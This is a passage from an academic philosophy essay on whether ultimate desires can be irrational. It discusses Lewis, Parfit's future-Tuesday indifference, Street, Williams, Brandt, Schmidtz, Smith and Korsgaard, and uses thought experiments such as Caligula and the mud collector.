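Buchanan and Dogramaci also have a more general argument, which doesn't require the two men to have the same desires. Whatever Karl does, we can make it rational by combining different beliefs with suitably different desires. Lewis agrees, since his exchange argument proved much the same thing, and he adds the principles of humanity to choose between the combinations. They answer that no principle of rationality could favour a love of green emeralds over a love of blue ones, which seems right. Lewis could say that what a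 person wants is sometimes indeterminate, but this doesn't help if the bold and cautious Karls definitely differ, as Buchanan and Dogramaci insist.

If uniqueness is true, Karl's evidence determines exactly which beliefs would be rational, so we attribute those to him. We then attribute whatever desires his actions serve best. Karl turns out to be perfectly rational, and so, apart from a few special cases, does everyone else, which is absurd. A Lewisian could avoid this if a great many desires were irrational no matter what else the person believed or did, because we couldn't then make every action rational just by choosing a desire to suit it. But Buchanan and Dogramaci think there are few or no such desires, and they doubt that even the desire for a saucer of mud is one.

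Elliott replies that Lewis never said the correct interpretation makes a person as rational as possible. He concedes that Lewis's earlier paper *Radical Interpretation* (1974) is easy to misread on related points, but in *Reduction of Mind* Lewis explicitly denies that only an ideally rational agent can have beliefs and desires. People overlook things and hold inconsistent views, and folk psychology includes this fact, so an interpretation that made Karl perfectly rational would match folk psychology badly.

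This seems a good answer to the argument from uniqueness, especially since Lewis assigns contents to inner states that recur in many people. If Karl is in a state that typically works as a desire to stay sober, and he gets drunk anyway, we needn't invent a desire that makes his drinking rational. Similarly, Lewis could say that the two Karls might be in different inner states, one of which typically works as the belief that the next emerald will be green, even if their behaviour would never differ. That explains the difference between them, but only if such states have recognisable typical roles in other people.

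Their doubt about the saucer of mud also partly misses Lewis's point. They ask whether it would be irrational to want mud, whereas Lewis claims that we should not normally interpret anyone as wanting it. He could maintain this even if the few people who did want it were making no mistake.

Another objection, which Elliott attributes to Anandi Hattiangadi and Orri Stefánsson, is that the theory is circular. To work out Karl's beliefs we need to know what he has experienced, but what he sees may depend partly on what he already expects. Elliott replies that Lewis interprets experiences, beliefs, desires and intentions together instead of settling the experiences first, so each interpretation has to agree with the others and with the physical facts at both ends. This removes the circle but makes the theory very hard to apply to an actual person.

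### How much depends on natural properties?

In *New Work*, Lewis says we have no idea how to solve the problem of interpretation if all properties are equally fit to be what people think about and want. Schwarz thinks this exaggerates the importance of naturalness. He observes that mud and mushroom soup are about equally natural, objectively speaking, so the presumption against wanting a saucer of mud must have some other source. He suggests that folk psychology could simply include the principle that people don't have a basic desire for a saucer of mud, along with many similar principles.

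Schwarz also suspects that ordinary principles of this kind would rule out most of the perverse interpretations without appealing to naturalness. A desire for soup that turns into a kangaroo is even more unusual than a desire for mud. He adds that Lewis relied on physics to identify the natural properties, and he doubts that folk psychology makes physics the final authority on what people want. Elliott agrees that naturalness isn't essential to the theory and thinks it mostly distracts readers.

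Schwarz is clearly right about mud, but his argument is less convincing about quaddition. Few people have ever considered whether anyone intends to quadd, and we could invent any number of similar operations. A separate principle for each would make a very long list, and a general principle covering them all would probably have to refer to some kind of similarity between cases.

Naturalness was the one part of Lewis's theory that might have given an objective reason for excluding a desire as an ultimate end. It can exclude the wish for an even number of weeks, but not the wish for mud. The only objection to the wish for mud is that, according to the theory by which we understand one another, human beings don't want such things.

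Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, concentrates on a different part of Lewis's work, his reply to Hilary Putnam. According to "global descriptivism", the correct interpretation of our language is roughly the one that makes our total theory of the world true. Putnam argued that far too many interpretations would do this, and Lewis answered that the correct one must also assign fairly natural properties to our words. Stalnaker takes Lewis to be defending this view, but Schwarz argues that Lewis didn't believe it and was only improving a position that Putnam had taken for granted. As evidence, Schwarz points out that global descriptivism ignores how people use words to communicate, which is central to Lewis's own theory of language.

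*New Work* supports Schwarz on this. Lewis grants that Putnam's problem may be misconceived because it treats language as a store of theory, and then sets language aside to discuss thought. So criticisms of global descriptivism, even if correct, don't automatically apply to the argument about C and V or to the limits on basic desires.

### Could Lewis still be a Humean?

Lewis defended the Humean theory of motivation, partly by arguing against Desire as Belief. He could consistently put limits on ultimate ends because the Humean theory is about what it takes to move someone to act, and his account of fit agrees with it. C alone never ranks one action above another. If V gave every world the same number, every action would have the same score, whatever the subject believed. An agent therefore always needs values as well as beliefs, even when the principles of humanity restrict what those values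 may be.

Under these restrictions, beliefs still don't determine desires. Two people could have the same beliefs (C) but different, quite ordinary values, such as a love of fame and a love of quiet. Lewis therefore isn't committed to the strongly anti-Humean view that rational people with the same beliefs must have the same ultimate ends.

Lewis has to qualify the common Humean claim that any belief can go with any desire. He can agree that belief and desire are distinct and that people who share a belief often want different things, but he can't accept that a person could have any basic desire at all while everything else about that person, and about other people, stayed the same.

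Lewis could agree with Hume that someone who would let the whole world be destroyed to avoid a scratched finger isn't going against reason, and still doubt that any human being has ever had this preference as a basic one. If the best interpretation of a man's behaviour and inner states did include this preference, he would have it, and Lewis's theory would provide no further ground for calling him irrational.

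## Can an intelligible desire still be irrational?

Lewis's theory gives us no grounds for calling a man irrational if he really prefers the end of the world to a scratched finger. Derek Parfit thought such grounds exist. In his view, a desire can be intelligible and rest on no false belief, but still be contrary to reason because of what it is for. He said in *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995) that anyone defending this view should start with simpler and less controversial reasons than ethical ones. His most famous example is about physical pain.

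### Indifference to future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a hedonist who cares greatly and equally about all his future experiences, except that he never minds what he will feel on a future Tuesday. Offered a mildly painful operation on Wednesday or a far more painful one on Tuesday, he chooses the one on Tuesday.

Parfit's stipulations matter because each one rules out an excuse. The man knows how much more the Tuesday operation will hurt, and he agrees that he will be the one suffering. He has no odd theory of time and knows that Tuesday is just part of a conventional calendar. Nor does he have any other belief that might justify him, such as that God gives extra credit for pain on Tuesdays. Throughout each Tuesday he cares in the normal way about what is happening to him, so he will mind the pain when Tuesday comes, and on Monday he knows this.

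Lewis might hesitate to attribute this desire to anyone, since it resembles the wish to live for an even number of weeks if one was born on a Monday. But the man schedules his operations to fit the desire and can tell us why. Lewis wants this kind of positive evidence for attributing a strange desire. We can also easily predict what the man will do, and his desires about six days of the week are much like ours.

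If we ask him why he prefers the agony, he can only say that it will be on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this is no reason, and writes, "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational." He uses "irrational" to mean "open to rational criticism", which is a matter of degree.

Parfit doesn't think a desire is irrational just because it is odd. He loves cold showers and others hate them, and many people can't bear the squeak of chalk though they don't mind very similar squeaks, but he considers none of them irrational. He even defends Thomas Nagel's example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon for no reason at all, calling it an excellent whim. He thinks a preference becomes open to criticism when someone has to choose between two pains and prefers the worse one. Even then the person may have a good answer, perhaps that he is doing penance or wants to toughen himself,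 but the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays has no answer of this kind.

Parfit thinks the man is irrational because he draws an arbitrary line, and he describes two milder characters who do the same. One cares equally about the next twelve months and half as much about everything later, so he would accept three weeks of pain thirteen months from now to avoid two weeks of pain eleven months from now. The other gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of his home, but not to those a quarter of a mile further out. Parfit says that caring about nobody else at all would be deplorable but perhaps not irrational, whereas this pattern is irrational. When some people told him that the Tuesday man was too crazy to be worth discussing, he replied that most of us care less about a pain the further off it is, and that the Tuesday man's attitude is similar but more obviously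 arbitrary.

It is harder to say which lines are arbitrary. In *Rationality and Time* (1984), Parfit imagines waking in hospital, unsure which of two patients he is. Either he had ten hours of surgery without anaesthetic yesterday, which a drug has made him forget, or he will have one hour of it later today. He would be greatly relieved to learn that he had the ten hours yesterday. Most people would feel the same, and few would call it irrational, although ten hours of pain is worse than one and the line between past and future is as sharp as the line between Tuesday and Wednesday. (By 1995 he doubted that anything could justify preferring the past pain.) So if we call a preference irrational just because the timing of a pain makes no difference to how it feels, we must say the same of the patient's relief. Parfit adds that whose pain it is also makes no difference to how it feels, so the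 same argument would count against people who care more about their own pain than about a stranger's.

The Tuesday man could also adapt an idea from Goodman and define "schmain" as any pain that doesn't fall on a Tuesday. He cares equally about all future schmain, and from his point of view we add a peculiar concern for one day of the week. We would reply that pain is what matters, not schmain. That seems right, but it is a claim about what is worth avoiding, and it doesn't follow from any rule of consistency.

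### The agony argument

The man could escape the charge of arbitrariness by ceasing to care about future pain on any day. Hauke, in *Against Subjectivism*, points out that this would only make his mistake bigger. Parfit's agony argument, in *On What Matters* (2011), does without the arbitrary line altogether. Its target is subjectivism about reasons, roughly the view that a person's reasons come from what she wants, or would want after informed deliberation. The argument, as Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, sets it out, is roughly this:

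1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, even someone with no present desire that avoiding it would serve.
2. If subjectivism were true, a person who had no such desire, even after informed deliberation, would have no such reason.
3. So subjectivism is false.

Philosophers have long complained that subjectivism can't explain why everyone has reason to be moral. Many subjectivists accept that some people have no such reason. As Sobel says, it is much harder to accept that some people have no reason to avoid agony, and Parfit considered this argument against subjectivism decisive.

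On Parfit's account, a person is in agony when she has a sensation that she intensely dislikes. She has no reason to dislike it, just as some people dislike cold showers for no reason. But given that she will dislike it, she has a reason to want to avoid it. Sobel accepts the first premise and attacks the second. He suggests that disliking a sensation may itself be a kind of desire, and an unusually well-informed one, because the person is feeling what she wants to be rid of. Parfit answers that we can dislike only what we are feeling now, so on Monday, a man who is indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays has no dislike for a subjectivist to appeal to. Sobel thinks Parfit's idea of subjectivism is surprisingly narrow. A broader version might count what the man will dislike on Tuesday as well as what he wants on Monday.

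A subjectivist who took this line could agree with Parfit that the man has a reason to choose Wednesday. She would then have to explain why he should be guided on Monday by an attitude that he doesn't yet have and doesn't care about having. Hume could not take this line, since for him only a present passion can oppose a passion. But the subjectivist would concede fairly little, because every reason would still come from somebody's attitudes, and she could go on denying that there is anything wrong with wanting mud.

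### Paying twice for the same appointment

We could try to show that the Tuesday man is irrational without assuming anything about what pain is worth. Suppose he has a mildly painful operation booked for Wednesday. On Monday the clinic offers to move it to Tuesday for $20, though the only surgeon on duty that day is clumsy and the operation will be agony. He pays, because on Monday he doesn't mind what he will feel on Tuesday. By Tuesday morning, the pain is no longer on a future Tuesday, and he fears it as much as anyone would. He pays another $20 to move the operation back to Wednesday. He now has his original appointment and $40 less.

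Like the academic bargaining with the dean, he can think ahead and refuse Monday's offer. Or he may pay extra for a booking that nobody can change, then suffer the agony he chose and spend Tuesday begging the clinic to cancel it. Either way, he wants something on Monday that he will want to prevent on Tuesday.

This looks like a procedural fault, because we can describe it without saying whether pain is bad. But his preferences needn't conflict at any one moment. To find a fault in him, we need a rule that a person's preferences should stay consistent over time, and many ordinary people would break it. Parfit gives the example of deciding to rip a plaster off his leg in five minutes and then, when the moment comes, easing it off hair by hair. Or suppose a woman divides the value of any reward by one plus the number of months she has to wait for it. In March, a reward worth 10 in May counts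 for 10 ÷ 3 = 3.3, and a reward worth 15 in June counts for 15 ÷ 4 = 3.75, so she would pay a little to exchange the first for the second. In May, the first counts for 10 and the second for 15 ÷ 2 = 7.5, so she would pay to exchange back. If losing money like this makes the Tuesday man irrational, it makes her irrational too.

The two faults can occur separately. The man who helps flood victims only within a mile of his home never pays to undo what he did yesterday unless he moves house, but Parfit still calls him irrational. Someone who pays to cancel her theatre tickets, then changes her mind and pays to rebook, loses money in the same way as the Tuesday man, but there is nothing wrong with wanting to see a play or wanting to stay in. So the clinic's two fees show a conflict over time, but not that Monday's preference is a bad one. Parfit's criticism of that preference would apply even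 if the man died on Monday night.

The man could end the conflict either by starting to care on Mondays about Tuesday's pain or by ceasing to care about the pain when Tuesday comes. A purely procedural theory gives no reason to prefer the first solution to the second.

### Street's defence

Sharon Street holds that what a person has reason to do ultimately depends on their own evaluative attitudes. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she argues that the Tuesday man no longer looks irrational, or at least not obviously so, once we describe him in detail. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a critical blog post, she distinguishes two ways of imagining him.

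On one reading, his preferences change at midnight. This is the man Parfit describes and the one who pays the clinic twice. Street points out that his earlier and later stages are effectively at war. The Monday stage plots to put the Tuesday stage through agony so that later stages can avoid a lesser pain, and the Tuesday stage tries to stop it. The post likens this to a new agent taking over the body once a week. We may well dislike what the Monday stage is doing, but perhaps because it resembles cruelty to somebody else. If so, our objection is moral, and we have mistaken it for a charge of irrationality.

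On the other reading, he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday. Street calls her version of this man Indy, and imagines that a bizarre evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle. On Tuesdays he still has the painful sensations but meets them calmly, as a Buddhist monk might meet the pain of hot coals. The clinic can sell him the Tuesday appointment, but it can't charge him to change it back, because he never regrets it. It is hard to say what mistake Indy is making, since he schedules his pain for days when it won't make him suffer, as most of us would if we could.

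The post objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one day that he no longer minded his aches, and infer that it was Tuesday. So he may be responding to a change in how pain feels to him, not to the date. To test Parfit's claim, we need a man whose psychology is the same all week and who cares about Tuesdays as such. The post then has Indy choose between intense suffering on Tuesday, inflicted by a machine that will if necessary brainwash him into thinking it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he does mind suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

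This is a good objection to using Indy as a stand-in for Parfit's man. Street could answer that the brainwashed man hates what is happening to him, so his stages are in conflict again. But he hates it only because he has the date wrong, and he would presumably endorse his earlier choice if someone told him what day it was. He therefore has a stable preference for terrible suffering, provided that it comes on a Tuesday. Parfit would say that he is making a mistake, and Street would disagree. One reader of the post wrote that they had been picturing the detached monk all along. The new version seemed irrational to them, but they suspected that they were filling in details the story left open.

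### Caligula and the anorexic

Street calls such characters "ideally coherent eccentrics". The philosopher Allan Gibbard describes two others. His ideally coherent Caligula aims only to make other people suffer as much as possible. His ideally coherent anorexic would rather starve to death than have a figure plump enough to keep her alive. Neither has any false belief or conflicting desire.

Real people with anorexia often want other things as well, such as friends or a career, and many misjudge their own size, so we can criticise their decision to starve by appealing to their other desires and beliefs. We cannot criticise Gibbard's imagined anorexic in this way, because she has no such conflicting desires or mistaken beliefs. Readers who feel certain that she is irrational may be thinking of a real patient. Gibbard himself holds that to call an act rational is to express one's acceptance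 of norms that permit it. On his view, we can sincerely call her irrational without claiming that she has overlooked a fact, because we are disagreeing with her about how to live.

Caligula is a harder case for Street, because most people feel strongly that he has a reason to stop. She replies that we should set aside our intuitions about strictly *moral* reasons, since these may differ from the reasons a person has overall. A commenter on exapologist's *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), a blog post about Street's theory, thinks that Caligula would surely not be morally good, whatever attitudes anyone had. If all reasons depend on attitudes, the commenter argues, then some truths about morality aren't truths about what people have reason to do. The commenter isn't sure that this is a problem. Anyone who thought that Steve was wicked to ignore the button,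 but not irrational, has already accepted something similar.

### Can intuition settle it?

Parfit's side has to accept that a person with all the facts and no conflicting desires can still be wrong about what is worth wanting, and that we may have no argument that would persuade him. It also has to explain which distinctions are arbitrary. Street has to accept that Caligula may be making no mistake, and that even our reasons to avoid our own future agony depend on what we happen to care about. Parfit says that if no desire is irrational, and it is rational to do whatever one believes will best fulfil one's present desires, then there is "no kind of act that must be irrational."

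Since both positions are consistent, Parfit relies heavily on our finding it obvious that agony is worth avoiding whatever day it falls on. Street argues against trusting this in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Natural selection would have made us dread future pain whether or not there was any independent reason to avoid it, so our feeling sure of such a reason is poor evidence that it exists. In 1995, Parfit answered J. L. Mackie's complaint that objective values would be too strange to exist by saying that if there can't be reasons for caring, there can't be reasons for believing either, and we might as well give up philosophy and science. That is a fair answer to a general suspicion of reasons, but a weaker one to Street. True beliefs about where predators are help an animal survive because they are true, whereas dreading pain would help it survive even if pain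 gave it no reason for anything.

Someone with a severe toothache will probably find this argument unconvincing, and feel that she knows pain is bad just by having it. But while the tooth hurts, she also dislikes the pain, so Parfit and the subjectivist both say she has a reason to stop it. They disagree about the man on Monday, who isn't in pain and doesn't care.

Even if Parfit is right about that man, the agony argument covers only a person's reasons to avoid her own agony. Caligula could accept it, take care to avoid future agony himself, and carry on torturing people. To criticise Caligula's ultimate end, Parfit would also need to claim that reason requires everyone to care about the needs of others. In *Reasons and Persons* he calls that claim controversial and deliberately leaves it open.

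## Can deliberation correct ultimate ends?

Caligula and the man indifferent to future Tuesdays have, by stipulation, already thought everything through, but hardly anyone else has. People want things they have never properly imagined, and their desires often conflict. So perhaps a person could improve her ultimate ends just by thinking harder, even if nobody can draw up a list of rational ends.

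### Starting from the motives one has

The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known account of this kind of thinking in *Internal and External Reasons* (1981). He starts with the idea that people have a reason to do whatever serves one of their desires, and shows why it needs refining. In his example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. Williams says that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, though he thinks he has. If he does drink it, we can explain why, and even say that he acted rationally given what he believed. A person can also have a reason without knowing it, because she is unaware of some fact that bears on what she wants.

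Williams calls reasons of this kind internal. In later work he said that a person has a reason to do something only if a "sound deliberative route" leads to it from the motives she already has. He counts loyalties, emotional habits and personal projects among these motives. He also takes deliberation to include much more than finding means to an end. A person might work out how to fit two aims into one day, decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to her, or settle what would make an evening entertaining.

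He also gives imagination a role. Someone who longs to retire to a remote island may lose the wish once he pictures February there, and someone who has never thought of keeping bees may start to want to. One might doubt that this is reasoning, since a blow to the head can also change what people want. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, suggests that the change is a matter of coherence. If imagining something for its own sake pleases a person, coherence requires him also to be disposed to bring it about when he can.

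Williams accepts that someone like Jack, who doesn't want the medicine that would save his life, may have no reason, in the internal sense, to take it. This is so if he really has no interest in his health, his lack of interest doesn't rest on a false belief, and he couldn't come to care by deliberating from his other motives. Williams adds that we seldom know all this to be true of anyone. When we tell such a person that he has a reason to take the medicine, we usually suspect that at some level he wants to be well.

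### Owen Wingrave's family

In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If his family say that he has a reason to enlist regardless of what he wants, they are claiming that he has an external reason. Williams argues against such reasons.

1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, he must be able to enlist for that reason, so it must be able to explain his doing so.
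2. The family tradition can't explain this by itself, since it has existed all along and hasn't moved him. He would have to come to believe that it gives him a reason.
3. Coming to believe this would give him a new motive. A stirring speech might have that effect, but anyone who believes in external reasons needs him to get there by deliberating correctly.
4. Deliberation has to start from motives he already has. If it could lead him from those to enlisting, his reason was internal after all, and if it couldn't, he has no rational way of getting there.

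Williams concludes that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else. We can still call a person selfish or cruel, but if we no longer appeal to his own motives, it is "bluff" to suggest that he is also irrational. On this view, we can say nearly everything we want to about Steve, who won't press the button to relieve other people's suffering.

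The argument depends heavily on the fourth step, which assumes that reasoning produces a new motive only from an old one. Humeans needed this principle against Nagel, and direction of fit didn't supply it. Williams thinks his opponents have to say what else correct deliberation could be, which is a fair demand. Parfit would answer that the man who deliberates correctly on Monday sees that Tuesday's agony is worth avoiding, just as someone who reasons well about evidence sees what it supports. Williams has shown that this answer needs a defence, but he hasn't refuted it.

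If Williams is right, where deliberation leads depends on where it starts. Suppose Owen has a brother who dislikes drill but takes a little pride in the family name. Both learn the same facts about the army and imagine a soldier's life equally vividly. The brother may end up wanting to enlist while Owen still doesn't, even if neither has made a mistake. The believers in green and grue emeralds were in much the same position.

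Williams admits that it is unclear how far deliberation could take someone. He sees no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion, and he thinks a good theory should preserve this vagueness. But the vagueness makes his view less restrictive than it first appears. If a sudden conversion to the military life could count as sound deliberation, Owen might have an internal reason to enlist, and his family could say that this was the reason they had meant all along.

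### A desire that survives the facts

The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a more exact test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, explains that the test applies to things people want for their own sake. The person repeatedly pictures the relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt calls this "cognitive psychotherapy", but he excludes much of what therapists do, including praise, rewards, relaxation exercises and the use of expert authority, because these could introduce someone else's values. A desire counts as irrational if it would not survive this process, and as rational otherwise.

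Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, describes one of Brandt's examples, a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy. This seems sensible. If the professor wants to stay only because he grew up with a vague horror of California, picturing the place accurately might rid him of it.

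But some desires survive only because they are deeply rooted. Brandt acknowledges that people learn some desires so early and so firmly that nothing will remove them, and he accepts that these count as rational. Sennett gives the example of an alcoholic who can't stop drinking even though he has lost his family, his job and his friends. He knows what drink has done to him. If repeatedly picturing it wouldn't weaken his craving, the craving passes Brandt's test, but passing doesn't seem to make it any better.

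Brandt could reply that a rational desire isn't always rational to act on, and that the man's other desires give him plenty of reason to stop. That is a good reason for him to stop drinking, but it doesn't explain why we should call the craving itself rational. Sennett suggests three categories instead of two. Desires that the facts would remove are irrational, desires that the facts would create or strengthen are rational, and desires that the facts wouldn't affect are neither. The mud collector's desire would probably be neither, which is close to what Hume would have said.

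The test can also condemn desires that aren't irrational. A woman who repeatedly pictured, in ideal detail, what would happen to her dinner after she swallowed it might well lose her appetite, but that wouldn't show that enjoying dinner was irrational. Brandt asks only for relevant information, but if information is relevant whenever it would change the desire, the facts about digestion are relevant. If it has to bear on whether dinner is worth enjoying, the test relies on the kind of value judgement that Brandt wanted to avoid. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that he has distinguished psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. The alcoholic's craving suggests that the test doesn't fully separate healthy desires from unhealthy ones either.

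### Choosing a vocation

Brandt asks what would happen to the desires a person already has. But people often don't yet know what they want, and have to decide. Richardson (1994) argues that they can decide rationally, even about their ultimate ends. One way is to make a vague end more definite. Richardson develops Aristotle's idea that a person should do this in whatever way best fits her other ends. Suppose a woman wants to do good in the world but also hates meetings and loves working with her hands. She has some reason to specify "doing good" as nursing or carpentry rather than chairing committees.

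In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) goes further and explains how someone could rationally acquire an ultimate end that she didn't already have in even a vague form. In his example, a teenager named Kate has no idea what to do with her life, but she wants a career of some kind. Schmidtz calls having a career a maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have other ends. She decides to become a surgeon, and in time she pursues surgery for its own sake.

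One objection is that surgery must then be only a means to having a career. Schmidtz answers that a person's reasons for choosing an end can differ from her reasons for pursuing it. If Kate had become a surgeon for the prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have lost her reason to carry on. But she achieved her goal of settling on a career when she chose surgery. She no longer has that goal, and her devotion to surgery doesn't depend on it.

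Kate can also compare possible careers before she chooses. She loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends all call her playing intolerable, and she wants to be good at what she does. Surgery suits her talents and is hard enough to absorb her. Patients would also depend on her, which would help her feel that her work matters. Schmidtz offers these as things to look for, not as a set procedure for choosing. If nothing settles the choice, she may do best to pick a career and hope to grow into it.

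All of this depends on what Kate already wants, such as to be competent and to have something to live for. Schmidtz argues that even these starting points can acquire a justification later. Kate begins with a bare instinct to survive, which gives her a reason to look for things to live for. Once she has found surgery, she has a reason to survive, because she wants to go on practising it. Each end then supports another, and none has to be accepted without justification.

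Schmidtz's account is attractive as a picture of how people grow up, but less reassuring as a way of correcting their ends. A bored young Caligula, looking for something to live for, might discover torture, which draws on his talents and is difficult enough to keep him busy. He doesn't care whether anybody depends on him. By Schmidtz's standards he seems to have chosen fairly well, and torturing people now gives him a reason to stay alive. Schmidtz doesn't claim to rule this out. He says his theory shows how ultimate ends can be rational "as choices, not as ends per se", and that it doesn't apply to someone who lacks both the desire to live and any other desire that could play the same role.

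### Would everyone end up in the same place?

Michael Smith once hoped to show that ideal deliberation would lead Caligula and Kate to the same ultimate ends. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he proposed that a thing is desirable for its own sake if everyone would want it for its own sake once their desires were immune to reasoned criticism. They would have no ignorance or error about what leads to what, and their desires would be suitably general and as coherent and unified as possible. Smith explains that "everyone" had to include every possible rational being. If all actual people happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be accidental and wouldn't show that pleasure was objectively worth wanting.

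*convergence ethics and a priori* (2005), a blog post, presents the idea that we have as much reason to expect convergence in fully coherent desires as in fully coherent a priori beliefs, which are beliefs that don't depend on experience, such as those of mathematics. Perhaps we do, but the comparison may instead give us reason to doubt that desires would converge. Someone who believes that emeralds are grue can have coherent probabilities too, and coherence alone won't make him agree with us.

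Smith argued instead that when a rational person changes her mind about what is desirable, her desires change too. People revise their moral beliefs by argument, testing principles against particular judgements and adjusting each to fit the other. He expected their beliefs about what is desirable to converge, and their desires to follow, as they became better at this and religious influence declined.

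Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argues that Smith doesn't adequately justify this confidence, or the claim that there can be normative reasons only if rational desires converge. It is hard to see what in the procedure would produce convergence. Suppose that Anna and Ben both love animals and bacon. They learn how farmers treat pigs, and each realises that these two desires conflict. Anna, who cares more about animals, gradually loses her taste for bacon. Ben, who cares more about bacon, decides that he loves dogs rather than animals in general. Both now have more coherent desires, but they disagree more than they did at the start.

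Smith now accepts that his argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names allude to the utilitarian Peter Singer and to T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully and rejects them on grounds he finds satisfactory. Shinger ends up with utilitarian beliefs and desires, and Shcanlon with ones based on what people owe to one another. If ideal reasoners must agree, at least one of them isn't ideal. To say which, we would need to know whose premises are credible. We can't settle that by appealing to what is really desirable, because the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to tell us what is desirable. In 1994 Smith had blamed such disagreements on group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he never showed how to identify either without already assuming the right answer. He still thinks that reason can criticise ultimate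 ends, but he now argues for this from what it takes to be a good agent.

Giving up convergence would have been a serious problem for the original theory. If a thing is desirable only when all ideal reasoners would want it, and they would agree on nothing, then nothing is desirable, not even relief from a toothache. Williams's view doesn't have this problem, because it implies that the woman with the toothache has a reason to see the dentist even if Caligula would never agree with her about anything.

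How much deliberation can change a person's ends depends largely on how disordered those ends are. Someone like the teenage Kate, whose wishes are half-formed and barely examined, could end up wanting things that would have astonished her a few years earlier. The mud collector knows the facts and wants only one thing, so there is almost nothing for deliberation to correct. Repeating the tests of information, imagination and coherence would also leave unchanged any ends that had already passed them all. So if two different sets of ends can pass, the tests can't guarantee that everyone will finish with the same one. That guarantee would require a test that only one set of ends could pass, and anyone who proposed such a test would have to explain how it differed from a list of approved ends.

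## Does being an agent commit one to certain ends?

Kant thought that at least one end needs no such list, because anyone who acts for reasons has already accepted it. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he claims that rational nature exists as an end in itself. Rational nature, which he also calls humanity, is roughly the capacity to set oneself ends and to reason about how to pursue them. An end in itself already exists, and people act for its sake by respecting it, whereas an end such as relief from a toothache is something to bring about.

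Kant says we must never treat humanity, in ourselves or in anyone else, merely as a means. A man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep treats the lender this way, because she couldn't agree to the loan if she knew what he was doing. Kant adds that we should help other people achieve their ends, as far as we can.

Kant's direct argument, which is very short, is that each of us necessarily thinks of our own existence as an end in itself, and every other rational being does so on the same grounds, so the principle holds for everyone. He also argues that the only actions we can consistently will to be a universal law are those that treat humanity as an end. Smith believes this conclusion, or something close to it, but admits that he doesn't understand the argument well enough to evaluate it.

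### From my ends to my humanity

The best-known modern version comes from Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity*, which takes the question "Why should I be moral?" seriously. Korsgaard thinks people who ask it want an account of rightness they could accept without losing their moral convictions, not just reassurance that being moral will benefit them.

Korsgaard's argument starts from the fact that people treat their own ends as worth pursuing. Suppose that Kate, now a surgeon, spends an evening playing the guitar badly. Playing badly isn't worth an evening in itself, but it matters to Kate, and she treats that as reason enough. She is then treating her own choice as able to make an end worth pursuing. Korsgaard argues that this makes sense only if Kate also values herself as a being who can choose ends. Kate could give up the guitar, or even surgery, and find other things to live for,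 but she would still be relying on her capacity to choose ends.

Parfit would reject the start of this argument, because he thinks relief from agony is worth having whether or not anyone chooses it. A Humean may also reject it, because the mud collector can want more saucers without thinking that they are worth wanting.

Even if Kate's choices give her ends their worth, it isn't obvious that the source of something's value must itself be valuable. A toothache makes it worth going to the dentist, but that doesn't make the toothache valuable. Korsgaard could answer that Kate doesn't defer to her toothache as she defers to her own choices. That difference is real, but it may show only that Kate trusts her choices.

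### From my humanity to everyone's

Suppose that Kate must value her own capacity to set ends. Korsgaard says that she must then value the same capacity in other people, and many critics think the argument fails here. To be consistent, Kate must admit that everyone else has as much reason to value their own capacity as she has to value hers. But two runners who each want to win can admit that the other has just as good a reason to want it, without wanting the other to win. Caligula could similarly agree that his victims have every reason to value their own capacity to set ends, and still go on harming them.

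Korsgaard answers that reasons are public. She compares them to the meanings of words, which, on Wittgenstein's view, cannot be entirely private. If someone you are tormenting shouts at you to stop, you understand her as giving you a reason and can't hear her words as mere noise. If she asks how you would like it, you have to think of her as someone whose reasons are like yours.

This is true of ordinary people, who find it hard to ignore a person pleading with them. But someone can understand another person's reason without sharing it. Caligula understands the pleas perfectly well and probably enjoys them. Without the step from valuing his own humanity to valuing other people's, Korsgaard's argument commits him only to the prudent end of looking after his own powers of choice.

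### Can a Humean explain why we should take the means?

Korsgaard (2008) has a separate argument that doesn't rely on the value of humanity. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, she asks where the requirement to take the means to our ends comes from. She concludes that this requirement can't exist unless reason also requires certain ends.

Korsgaard argues that principles about means depend on principles about ends. Jack, for example, wants to get married next year and knows that he must take his medicine first, but he doesn't take it. On Korsgaard's reading, Hume identifies a person's end with what he wants most, and what he wants most with what he actually does. If so, marrying wasn't really Jack's end, and he has broken no rule. We can fault him only if his end still has some authority over him when it has failed to move him. Korsgaard thinks it can have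 this authority only if adopting an end means committing oneself to it, and not just feeling drawn to it. She thinks Jack could hardly commit himself to marrying if he saw no reason to marry.

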